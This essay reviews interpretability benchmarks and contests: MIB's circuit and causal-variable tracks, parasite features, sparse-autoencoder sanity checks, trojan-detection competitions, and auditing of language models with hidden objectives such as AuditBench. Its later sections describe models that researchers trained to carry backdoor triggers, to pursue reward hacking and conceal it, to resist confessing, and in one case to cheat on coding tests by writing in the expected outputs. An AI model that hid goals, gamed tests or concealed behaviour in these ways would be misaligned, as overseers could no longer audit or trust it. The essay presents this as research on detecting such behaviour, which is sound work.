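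Later research found that faithfulness scores can also rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated discovery methods 30 times per task with different random seeds, then compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Sometimes the more faithful circuit did worse on new inputs. In these misranked pairs, the more faithful circuit performed 11.75 percentage points worse on average for one discovery method with components set to zero. That average leaves out correctly ranked pairs, so it doesn't show how often misranking occurs.

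*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, addresses this by reporting six kinds of evidence instead of one, including whether a circuit holds up under more than one type of intervention, on new samples of the data, and with a range of corrupted inputs, how it compares with random circuits, and whether it transfers to another setting. This is probably better science, but it is harder to turn into a leaderboard, because someone must decide whether a stable circuit that transfers badly should rank above an unstable one that transfers well.

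*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that averaging over the test items can hide failures too. If a circuit has f = 0.5 on half the sentences and 1.5 on the other half, its average f is 1 and its CMD is zero, although it doesn't match the network on any sentence.

### The column with a known circuit

MIB includes one network whose true circuit is known. It comes from InterpBench, a collection of small networks that researchers trained to follow chosen circuits. For this network, MIB compares the entrant's ranking of connections directly with the true circuit. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should average 0.5.

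This column is empty for all three teams in the 2025 contest's results table. It was the only part of the benchmark that could have shown whether circuits with a better CPR or CMD were also more accurate.

Some of the baselines do have scores there, and these match CPR and CMD poorly:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | CPR, GPT-2 names | CMD, GPT-2 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
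| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 1.82 | 0.03 |

EAP-IG (inputs), the baseline that entrants had to beat, had the highest CPR of these four methods on GPT-2 but was the worst at finding the known circuit. Attribution patching with averages had a CMD about ten times that of the counterfactual version but ranked the true connections slightly better.

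This evidence is weak because it comes from one small network. Random rankings scored 0.44 rather than the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. All four methods clearly beat the random rankings, so they captured real information about the circuit. But if faithfulness on language models reliably predicted accuracy on known circuits, CPR and CMD should agree with the first column more closely than they do.

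Brunello and colleagues also compared their circuits with the best-studied circuit in the field, which Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. They recovered 97.5% of its components but only 47.6% of its connections. These figures don't count anything the method wrongly included, so a circuit that contained the entire network would score 100% on both. Wang and colleagues' own tests also showed that the hand-made circuit is an imperfect reference, but missing about half of its connections is still a large gap for a method that ranked near the top of the leaderboard.

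The contest's higher scores are poor evidence of better explanations. The gains in CPR came from circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the network does. CMD hardly improved on the same hidden data, and no entrant was tested against a known circuit. The benchmark did separate methods that find something from methods that find nothing, and it showed that one method failed to carry over from GPT-2 to Qwen.

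Contests would be better if every entrant had to submit circuits for several networks with known answers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight combinations of model and task to InterpBench, and trains a second network to recognise circuits in some of them and find them in others. Organisers would have to train new networks for each contest and keep the circuits secret, since entrants could otherwise copy the published answers.

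### Later results and the 2026 workshop

Arad and colleagues left the leaderboard open after the contest, and researchers have continued to use the benchmark in their papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. The paper reports only the best-performing variant of RelP, which could make the method look slightly better than it is if that variant was chosen using the same test items.

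*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows that the choice of score can decide which method wins. It compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with a rival called MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task from the public test. MAttr would have won a ranking by CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. The paper instead sums 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations, so that higher is better, and gets 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. The average CMD is therefore about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr, and MAttr's average is worse than random circuits usually get.

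Both comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, and *Slaying the Hydra* used test data that anyone can consult without limit. The two-submission limit and the private test set protect only results submitted to the leaderboard.

BlackboxNLP's 2026 call for papers introduced a special track on reproducibility instead of a second circuit contest. It invited researchers to recheck published interpretability results with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, and with other models and measures, and it said negative results were welcome. This seems sensible, because in the first contest the baseline's score differed more between laboratories than it did from the winner's score.

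Even a circuit with a CMD of zero would be only a list of connections. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks score where a computation takes place but leave people to work out what each part does. For the Mary and John sentence, a perfect entry would identify the right attention heads but not show that some of them detect a repeated name. The paper proposes a benchmark in which AI agents must explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together. It uses InterpBench networks, whose builders know the correct explanation.

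## Scoring features and causal variables

MIB's second track tests claims about what information a network's activity carries. Each task comes with a proposed algorithm and a causal variable from it, which is an intermediate quantity such as the carried digit in addition. Entrants must identify which part of the network's activity holds that quantity.

### Swapping the carried digit

People who add 17 and 25 on paper first add 7 and 5, write down the 2 and carry a 1 to the tens column. Mueller and colleagues wrote this procedure as a small program. To test whether some activity in a language model plays the role of the carried digit, the evaluator uses an interchange intervention:

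1. It runs the network on 17 + 25, the base problem. The carried digit is 1 and the network answers 42.
2. It runs the network on 30 + 47, the source problem, in which there is nothing to carry, and records the activity that supposedly holds the carried digit.
3. It runs the network on 17 + 25 again, but replaces that activity with the recorded version.
4. It makes the same swap in the program. With the carried digit set to 0, the program finds only three tens and outputs 32.
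5. It compares the two outputs. If the network also answers 32, the pair counts as a match.

Although 32 is arithmetically wrong, it matches the prediction. The network would be unlikely to produce it by accident, because it is the answer to neither problem.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs on which network and program agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

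The evaluator leaves out problems that the network gets wrong without any intervention. In half of the addition pairs, the source problem is random, so the swap should change the answer only about half the time. In the other pairs, the swap should always change the answer. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 25%, so a score of 30% is only about five percentage points better than doing nothing.

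### Distributed alignment search

A network might spread the carried digit over thousands of neurons that also carry other information, so swapping any one of them would have little effect. Distributed alignment search deals with this by choosing new axes for the activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis.

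If h is the list of numbers that makes up the activity, the method calculates z = Rh, where R is a rotation. It replaces a few coordinates of z with those from the source problem, then rotates back. When it swaps only one coordinate, R in effect picks out a direction u of length 1, and the new activity is

h′ = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base) u.

The method measures how far apart the two problems lie along u and moves the base activity by that distance in the same direction. It leaves the part of the base activity at right angles to u unchanged.

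Gradient descent adjusts initially random directions until the network's answers after a swap match the program's as often as possible. The directions are therefore trained to represent a specific variable, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about the task.

Geiger's team introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) and found perfect matches for two variables, one for whether two items were equal and the other for whether one word entailed another. But the second could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words, so even a perfect score can leave it unclear what the network represents.

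In MIB, a featurizer is any invertible function that re-expresses the activity. Entrants submit a trained featurizer, its inverse and the coordinates meant to hold the variable. Of the methods Mueller and colleagues tried, distributed alignment search did best overall. On the carried digit in Llama-3.1, it averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% in the best layer. On Gemma-2 it averaged 31%, which they describe as chance. They suspect the results differ because only Llama-3.1 has a single token for each two-digit number.

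They suggest that these models may not represent the carried digit, or may store it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Either way, they write, "Future submissions that beat baselines will require genuine progress."

### One team and two methods

Only one team entered this track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP contest, and eight of its nine members had also worked on the ensemble entry in the circuit track. Arad and colleagues describe the team's two methods, which both extend distributed alignment search. The "non-linear" method passes the features through a small neural network during training. The "orthogonal" method leaves out that network and keeps only tanh, a fixed function that squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1, so despite its name it is also not purely a rotation.

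The team did best on RAVEL, where the model completes prompts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". The causal variables are the city's continent, country and language. Swapping in another city's continent should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the country. In half of the tests, the prompt is about an attribute that wasn't swapped, so an intervention that did nothing would score at least 50%.

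These are the results for Llama-3.1, as percentages. The first figure is the average over layers, and the figure in brackets is the score for the best layer.

| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carried digit | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |
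| Position of the right choice | 77 (91) | no entry | 81 (94) |
| The right choice itself | 94 (100) | no entry | 95 (100) |

The gains on cities, between 8 and 12 percentage points, are too large to be luck, since with 1,000 test items the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. The country result is the most striking, because the baseline's 58% was not far above the score for doing nothing. The last two rows come from the 50 questions about coloured objects, which are too few for a four-point gain to mean much. On the carried digit, the orthogonal method did no better than the baseline.

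Arad and colleagues call the gains significant but warn that very flexible featurizers can find potentially any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. They ask for more controls to make sure that the featurizer has not itself learned the variable. In the carried-digit example, the network's activity contains information about both numbers, because the network needs it to answer. A sufficiently powerful featurizer could use that information to compute whether 7 + 5 exceeds 9, then change the activity so that the answer comes out right. The swap would succeed even if the network never computed a carried digit.

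### When any network matches any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three colleagues prove that this can happen for any algorithm. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. There are only countably many possible inputs. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity, in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
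3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm can be laid out in order along the layers of the network.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some invertible map makes the network match the algorithm on every interchange intervention. The proof relies on the map having very few restrictions. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, so the map can identify exactly which inputs a swap has combined. Uncountably many patterns lead to any given output, but only countably many swaps are possible, so the map can assign each swap a pattern that produces the output the algorithm requires.

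Such a map is more like a huge lookup table than an explanation. Building it would require complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. The team therefore tried to learn such maps in practice, using invertible neural networks as featurizers.

The experiments used a version of the Mary and John task and the Pythia language models, which have between 31 million and 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the flexible featurizer, the match was 100% even for untrained networks with random weights, which could not do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer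 featurizer scored almost perfectly at every stage. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

Memorisation seems to explain this. The main experiment used the same names in the training and test sentences. When the team tested the 410-million-weight model on new names, the featurizer no longer worked on the untrained network. On the trained network, it still matched perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. So the practical danger is smaller than the theorem suggests, if the test data are really new.

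This may not undermine the contest results much, because the entrants' methods were much simpler than an eight-layer network. The non-linear method used its extra network only during training. If the featurizer it submitted was close to a rotation, the theorem has little bearing on it.

The average over layers still calls for caution, because a variable may exist in only some of a network's layers, and a method that finds it in all of them may get a better average for a bad reason. In another experiment, on a small network that compared pairs of items, rotations found the proposed variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. With flexible featurizers, this difference disappeared. In the contest, though, the scores for cities also rose in the best layer, by 6 to 15 points, so the improvement did not come only from gains in the weak layers.

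### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear featurizer can produce a misleading match. Its example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which a singular masculine subject takes a singular verb and a singular feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but such a model's activity probably has one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A featurizer can connect the two, so that swapping the gender changes the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature, and they found one for this rule in a Pythia model with a billion weights.

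The difference between a rotation and a general linear map is important here. For a linear map that swaps one coordinate, the new activity is

h′ = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w.

The map reads the difference between the two inputs along r and writes it along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. In a general linear map they can differ, as long as r · w = 1. If s is a steering direction at right angles to r, w can be r + λs, with λ arbitrarily large.

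For example, suppose masculine subjects lie at −1 along r and feminine ones at +1, and the activity has to move 10 units along s before the verb changes. A linear map with λ = 5 moves it that far. A rotation has to use a single direction between r and s. The best one, halfway between them, moves the activity only one unit along s, or half the distance between the two groups. Rotations are therefore less likely to create parasite features, but they can do so when a small move along s is enough to change the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove this under stricter conditions than they need for linear maps.

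They then turned to MIB's carried digit in Llama-3.1, which a rotation alone could not reliably isolate, as the benchmark's results had already shown. When they added an adjustable linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps began to work. By the leaderboard's standard, they appeared to have found the missing variable.

To check the discovery, the team trained the same kind of featurizer to make the carried digit change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With a change of 7, for example, removing the carried digit in 17 + 25 should give 35. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the featurizer succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, so its success with 10 is not evidence that Llama-3.1 carries the one.

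Sutter and colleagues also removed the two coordinates from the network's activity. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the network hardly uses the two coordinates, although other components may have compensated. Llama-3.1 might still store a carried digit in some other way.

Mueller and colleagues were therefore probably too confident in this column of the leaderboard. An entrant could beat the baseline by a wide margin with a parasite feature, and might honestly believe the feature was real.

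Researchers were already disagreeing about whether such features are always illusions. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described interventions that worked by combining a direction the network ignores with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction does not by itself make an explanation wrong. Sutter and colleagues answer that a feature is unfaithful if it joins two causally unrelated directions, but they admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network. Their control with the numbers from 1 to 9 is more convincing than their definition, because it shows that almost any effect they asked for would pass the test.

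### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Sparse autoencoders are trained without the answer, so they are less exposed to this problem, but they do badly on the same benchmark for a different reason. Mueller and colleagues let a program choose whichever features gave the best interchange accuracy, then did the same with ordinary neurons. On Llama-3.1, the autoencoder's features averaged 64% for a city's continent and 50% for its country, compared with 68% and 53% for neurons. On Gemma-2, they averaged 51% for the position of the right choice, compared with 63% for neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide better units of analysis than neurons, but they generally didn't for these variables.

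SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, would not have revealed this because it compares sparse autoencoders only with one another. The top scorer could be no better than using no autoencoder. AxBench, also from 2025, tests steering, which means changing a model's output by pushing its activity in a chosen direction. It includes simpler methods for comparison, and Mueller and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders performed poorly against those too.

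*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asks how well an autoencoder would score if it had hardly learned any features. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction of each feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained normal autoencoders and three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
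- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The feature directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens of web text, mainly using the activity of a middle layer of Gemma-2. Each autoencoder for that model had 73,728 features. The team reports these scores for one popular design, where 1 is the best possible:

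| Measure | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A language model describes when a feature is active, and the explanation score measures how well that description predicts the feature's activity on other text. Sparse probing follows SAEBench's procedure and measures how closely single features correspond to known concepts such as sentiment. Causal editing uses the RAVEL questions about cities. The handicapped version scored slightly higher on causal editing.

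These results count against the measures, but the baselines are less random than they may sound, because each version still learns half of the autoencoder. The soft-frozen limit also lets a feature learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that it has learned, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of activity here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline's scores may therefore reflect how little an autoencoder needs to change its directions as much as they reflect the weakness of the tests.

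Korznikov and colleagues suspect something similar, because they noticed that in ordinary training the directions stay near their starting points while the reconstruction error falls quickly. Small adjustments may therefore account for most of the improvement. Their experiment with artificial data supports the broader criticism, since three of the four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features. A leaderboard for sparse autoencoders should at least show the frozen versions beside the entries, so readers can see that an explanation score of 0.90 is only 0.03 better than a frozen autoencoder's.

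### Which repairs a leaderboard could enforce

Researchers have suggested several ways to stop featurizers from inventing variables. None of them catches everything.

| Repair | What it catches | What it can miss | Could organisers enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations | Featurizers that compute the variable themselves | Some parasite features | Yes, by checking the submitted matrix |
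| Test on new inputs | Memorised names or numbers | Parasite features | Yes, with hidden data |
| Repeat on an untrained network | Matches that need no learned computation | Parasite features that exist only after training | Only if they run the training code |
| Repeat with a control variable | Featurizers that can produce almost any effect | Errors that the chosen control does not share | Only if they run the training code |

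Limiting the featurizer is the simplest rule, and there is good evidence that it helps. In another experiment, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* trained small networks to decide whether "A and B, or B and C" was true by following a chosen algorithm, so the correct algorithm was known. One network learned to work out "A and B" and "B and C" separately. With the featurizer limited to a rotation, that algorithm matched the network perfectly in the layer where the team had put it. A rival algorithm, which works out "A or C" and then checks B, matched only about 75% of the time. In a network trained to follow the rival, the rival matched perfectly and the first algorithm matched about 65% of the time. With flexible featurizers, both algorithms matched both networks almost perfectly.

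However, several studies have found that networks store some variables in ways that a rotation cannot isolate, and a contest limited to rotations would count a correct account of such a variable as a failure. One compromise would be to rank rotations, linear maps and non-linear maps separately, so that nobody could win simply by using a more powerful featurizer.

Requiring new inputs is also easy, but it would not catch a parasite feature whose false connection generalises to new examples. MIB already holds back some names, and organisers could hold back certain combinations of digits in the same way. Sutter and colleagues built a parasite feature in which the topic of a review (films or food) controlled whether Llama-3.1 judged it positive or negative. It worked on nouns and adjectives that the featurizer had never seen, making the intended judgement about 37 times as likely relative to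 the other.

The control variable is the best test for that problem. Probing researchers faced the same weakness earlier, and in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe could memorise. Arora and colleagues later applied the idea to causal interventions. For the carried digit, organisers could subtract the average accuracy for changes of 1 to 9 from the accuracy for a change of 10. If the parasite feature scored 98% for 10 and 97% for the others, its final score would be one point. A real carried digit should score much higher, because the featurizer would work for 10 and mostly fail for the rest.

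Entrants who supplied their own control results could raise this score by training the control featurizer badly, and they could game a comparison with an untrained network in the same way. Organisers would therefore have to ask for the training program instead of the finished featurizer, run it themselves on the real variable and on several controls, and keep the controls secret until the deadline. That would take much more computer time than MIB's present system, which only has to run a featurizer that is already trained. The organisers of the 2025 contest could probably have done this, since they had one team and two methods to check.

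## Contests to find planted or hidden behaviour

Organisers can plant a known answer in an ordinary, full-sized network by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) until it does something unusual, which they keep secret. Contestants search for the planted behaviour, and the referee scores what they find. The network can be as large as the organisers can afford to train, which is a big advantage over the tiny networks of Tracr and InterpBench.

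The drawback is that the organisers know what the network does but not how. A contestant might find the behaviour by trying many inputs or noticing something odd about the weights, and would deserve full marks without explaining any of the network's computations. These contests therefore measure whether a method helps people find faults. Many people want interpretability for that purpose, but a high score is only indirect evidence that anyone has understood a mechanism.

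### Detecting trojans with simple statistics

The early contests used planted trojans, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a classifier might label photographs correctly unless they contain a certain pattern of pixels, in which case it labels them as trucks. Ordinary testing will probably miss a trojan because the network behaves normally without the trigger.

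In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe a contest they held at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. In the main track, half of 3,000 small image classifiers contained a trojan. Contestants could study a third of the networks, labelled as trojaned or clean, and then had to identify which networks contained trojans among ones they had not seen. The organisers made this harder by starting each trojaned network from a clean one and penalising differences from clean networks.

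The organisers used AUROC, the ranking score that MIB uses for its known circuit. The best existing detector scored 73.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The winning team, Exness, scored 99.98%. On three of the four datasets, it did well just by fitting a simple regression to summary statistics of each layer's weights. This method is useful for screening downloaded networks, but it doesn't show what the trojan does.

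Contestants did much worse when they had to describe the trigger. In one track, they had to mark where the trigger went in the image. The score was the area of overlap between the guess and the true location, divided by the total area the two covered. The winner scored 28.4%, while the best existing method scored 6.6%.

Another track asked contestants to plant trojans that three standard detectors would miss. The organisers scored each entry by the highest AUROC among the three detectors, and lower scores ranked better. They had overlooked that an AUROC of 30% is as informative as one of 70%, because a defender can reverse the detector's verdicts. Contestants therefore had an incentive to push the score below 50%, which made their trojans easier to find. Scoring the distance from 50% would have removed this incentive. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the winners still beat the baseline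 after allowing for the mistake.

For a final round, the organisers used one of the best evasion methods to build 1,000 new networks. The standard detectors did little better than chance on most measures, but two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues call this good news for defenders, since it suggests that planting a trojan without leaving traces in the weights is difficult. Detection would be harder in practice, though, because defenders are unlikely to get hundreds of labelled examples from an attacker.

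### A thousand triggers that nobody found

The 2023 contest moved to language models, and the task was to find the triggers themselves. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the setup. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 harmful strings, such as damaging computer commands, and gave each string ten triggers. One trigger was the innocent sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Contestants received the weights, all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

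The ranking averaged two measures. The first was how closely the model's output matched the harmful string when given the contestant's trigger. The second, recall, was how closely the contestant's triggers resembled the planted ones, judged by shared words and phrases. The winning entry scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on recall, for an average of 0.577. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall.

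The winners could make the model produce almost any of the target strings, but had learned essentially nothing about what the organisers planted. They used greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that needs access to the model's weights. It uses gradients to estimate which changes to a prompt will make the target string more likely, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting prompts are often gibberish, but they work just as well as the planted sentences.

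*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a blog post by a winning team, describes starting the search from known planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. In the final version of the smaller model, it did so for about a third of them. From the rest, small changes led to prompts that produced the target string more reliably than the planted trigger did. The answer key therefore listed ten of the very large number of prompts that worked for each string, and nothing in the model's output distinguished those ten from the others.

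The team also tried to work out what fine-tuning had done inside the model, but failed, which it blamed on the organisers' extra training against search methods. It did find that a search for one string's trigger sometimes finished within three steps if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated string. The team wondered whether planting the trojans had created a shared structure that linked them. Mechanistic interpretability could answer this kind of question, but the contest gave no marks for doing so.

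*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), whose author also took part, concludes that the gap between the two measures casts doubt on using such methods to audit models. That seems right for recovering triggers, but an auditor who finds any prompt that produces a dangerous command has still found a danger. The bigger problem is that the contestants had a list of the dangerous commands. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real auditor would not have that list or any sample triggers, and often would not have the original model either.

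### Pictures for crowdworkers

Stephen Casper, who set the 2023 puzzles about hidden labelling rules, also helped to organise a contest that scored explanations by whether people could use them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The contest used an ImageNet classifier with 16 trojans, 12 of them public and 4 secret. An earlier paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper and others, 2023), describes three kinds of trigger: a small patch stuck onto the image, a visual style such as jaguar fur, and an object that occurs naturally in the picture, such as a fork.

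For each public trojan, entrants submitted ten pictures or captions meant to reveal the trigger. The organisers showed them to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best method before the contest had reached 49%. Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fooled the network.

This measure has an obvious weakness. The entrants knew the twelve public triggers, so they could adjust their methods until the pictures looked right. The four secret trojans were a better test. A spoon made the network answer "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". Five entries made guesses:

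| Entry | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson (TextCAVs) | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | 1 of 4 |

These results are impressive because the possible answers included almost any object, and the secret trojans worked on only 18% to 40% of suitable images. Nicolson's method, which *TextCAVs* (2024) presents in full, translates a word into a direction in the network's activity and measures how strongly that direction affects a given label. It then repeats this on a clean network, where "carrot", for example, should have no effect on "drum", and looks for words that affect the label only in the trojaned one.

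The style trojans were the hardest to find, although they worked on 82% to 100% of images. These methods can therefore miss a strong, consistent behaviour, perhaps because people find it harder to recognise a texture in a synthetic picture than an object such as a spoon. The tools would have looked much better in a contest that planted only objects than in one that planted only styles.

### From auditing games to AuditBench

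Trojans need a trigger, but the hidden behaviours that worry AI developers are more like tendencies or goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues turned the search for a hidden goal into a game. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

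In one of the game's techniques, the auditor makes a chat model write the user's half of a conversation instead of the assistant's half, which it was trained to write. The resulting text may reveal things the model has learned to leave out of its own replies.

Three successes out of four teams is too small a sample to compare tools, and people who know the answer cannot play again. Other researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made this into a benchmark of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They then trained a version of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, in four ways for each behaviour:

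- To plant the behaviour, they used either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents that described a fictitious model with the behaviour.
- To stop the model from confessing, they trained it either on discreet replies alone, or on discreet replies together with confessions marked as examples to avoid. The second method worked better.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The team ran every combination of target and tool 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

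| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts from the investigator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
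| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

With so many runs, luck explains little of the difference between 35.5% and 58.0%. But there are only 14 behaviours, so the tools could rank differently on another set.

AuditBench would also need new hidden behaviours before anyone could use it as a contest. Its 14 behaviours are public, and an entrant has ten guesses. An agent that ignored the target model and named any ten of the 14 would succeed on 71% of the models (10/14), well above the best tool's success rate.

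### White-box tools against black-box questioning

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or internal activity. The three best tools in AuditBench are all black-box. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activity in a middle layer into words) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activity).

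White-box tools helped most on the easiest models, those that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same weaker training. With the stronger training, they lowered success by about 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 on conversation models. Averaged over the four groups, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Honesty steering caused much of the loss because it made models admit to faults they did not have. The other four tools alone would be roughly three points ahead of plain chat.

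White-box tools became less useful as the organisers trained the models more strongly against confessing, which gives sceptics of white-box auditing a stronger argument than the overall ranking does. The organisers did nothing to hide the behaviour from someone who looks inside the models, so if internal activity reveals what a model conceals in conversation, white-box tools should have gained an advantage.

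The comparison was arguably uneven. The best black-box tools came with a helper model that wrote up to 100 prompts at a time, following the investigator's hints. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than plain chat. Three of the white-box tools offered only a fixed report on 50 general prompts, so an investigator who suspected a bias about Russia could not use them to see the model's activity while it discussed Russia. The results may therefore reflect the helper more than black-box access.

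The winning tool also did well partly because of how the organisers happened to plant the behaviours. The tool, which has a model continue raw text, found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have found only about 31% in the conversation-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own quirk will tend to write more of them when it produces plain text, but a model whose quirk came from ordinary training probably would not.

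White-box tools helped find some planted behaviours but not others. In one version of the model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two black-box tools. After the autoencoder showed features about government and regulation, the investigator asked about specific policies. No white-box tool helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but making the model write the user's messages did, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

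Investigators also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have connected these features to the cheating, and much stronger models are now available.

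Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. White-box auditing may therefore still prove valuable for some kinds of concealment. For the behaviours in AuditBench, however, the available white-box tools added little to what an auditor could learn from a large batch of good prompts.

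### Traces left by planting

Why do white-box methods look so much better in some other studies? Part of the answer is that planting a behaviour can leave a mark that has little to do with the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 fine-tuned models. They compared each one with the model it came from:

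1. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and averaged over the texts: δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original).
3. They translated δ into words, using a method that inserts it into a prompt and reads off the model's next word.
4. They added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered unrelated requests.

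One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its δ translated into words like "culinary". When the team added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a cake-baking method.

An AI agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without questions, it did so for 82%. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. That agent probably could have done better with the tricks that worked in AuditBench, such as making the models continue raw text, so the advantage of white-box access here may be smaller than these figures suggest.

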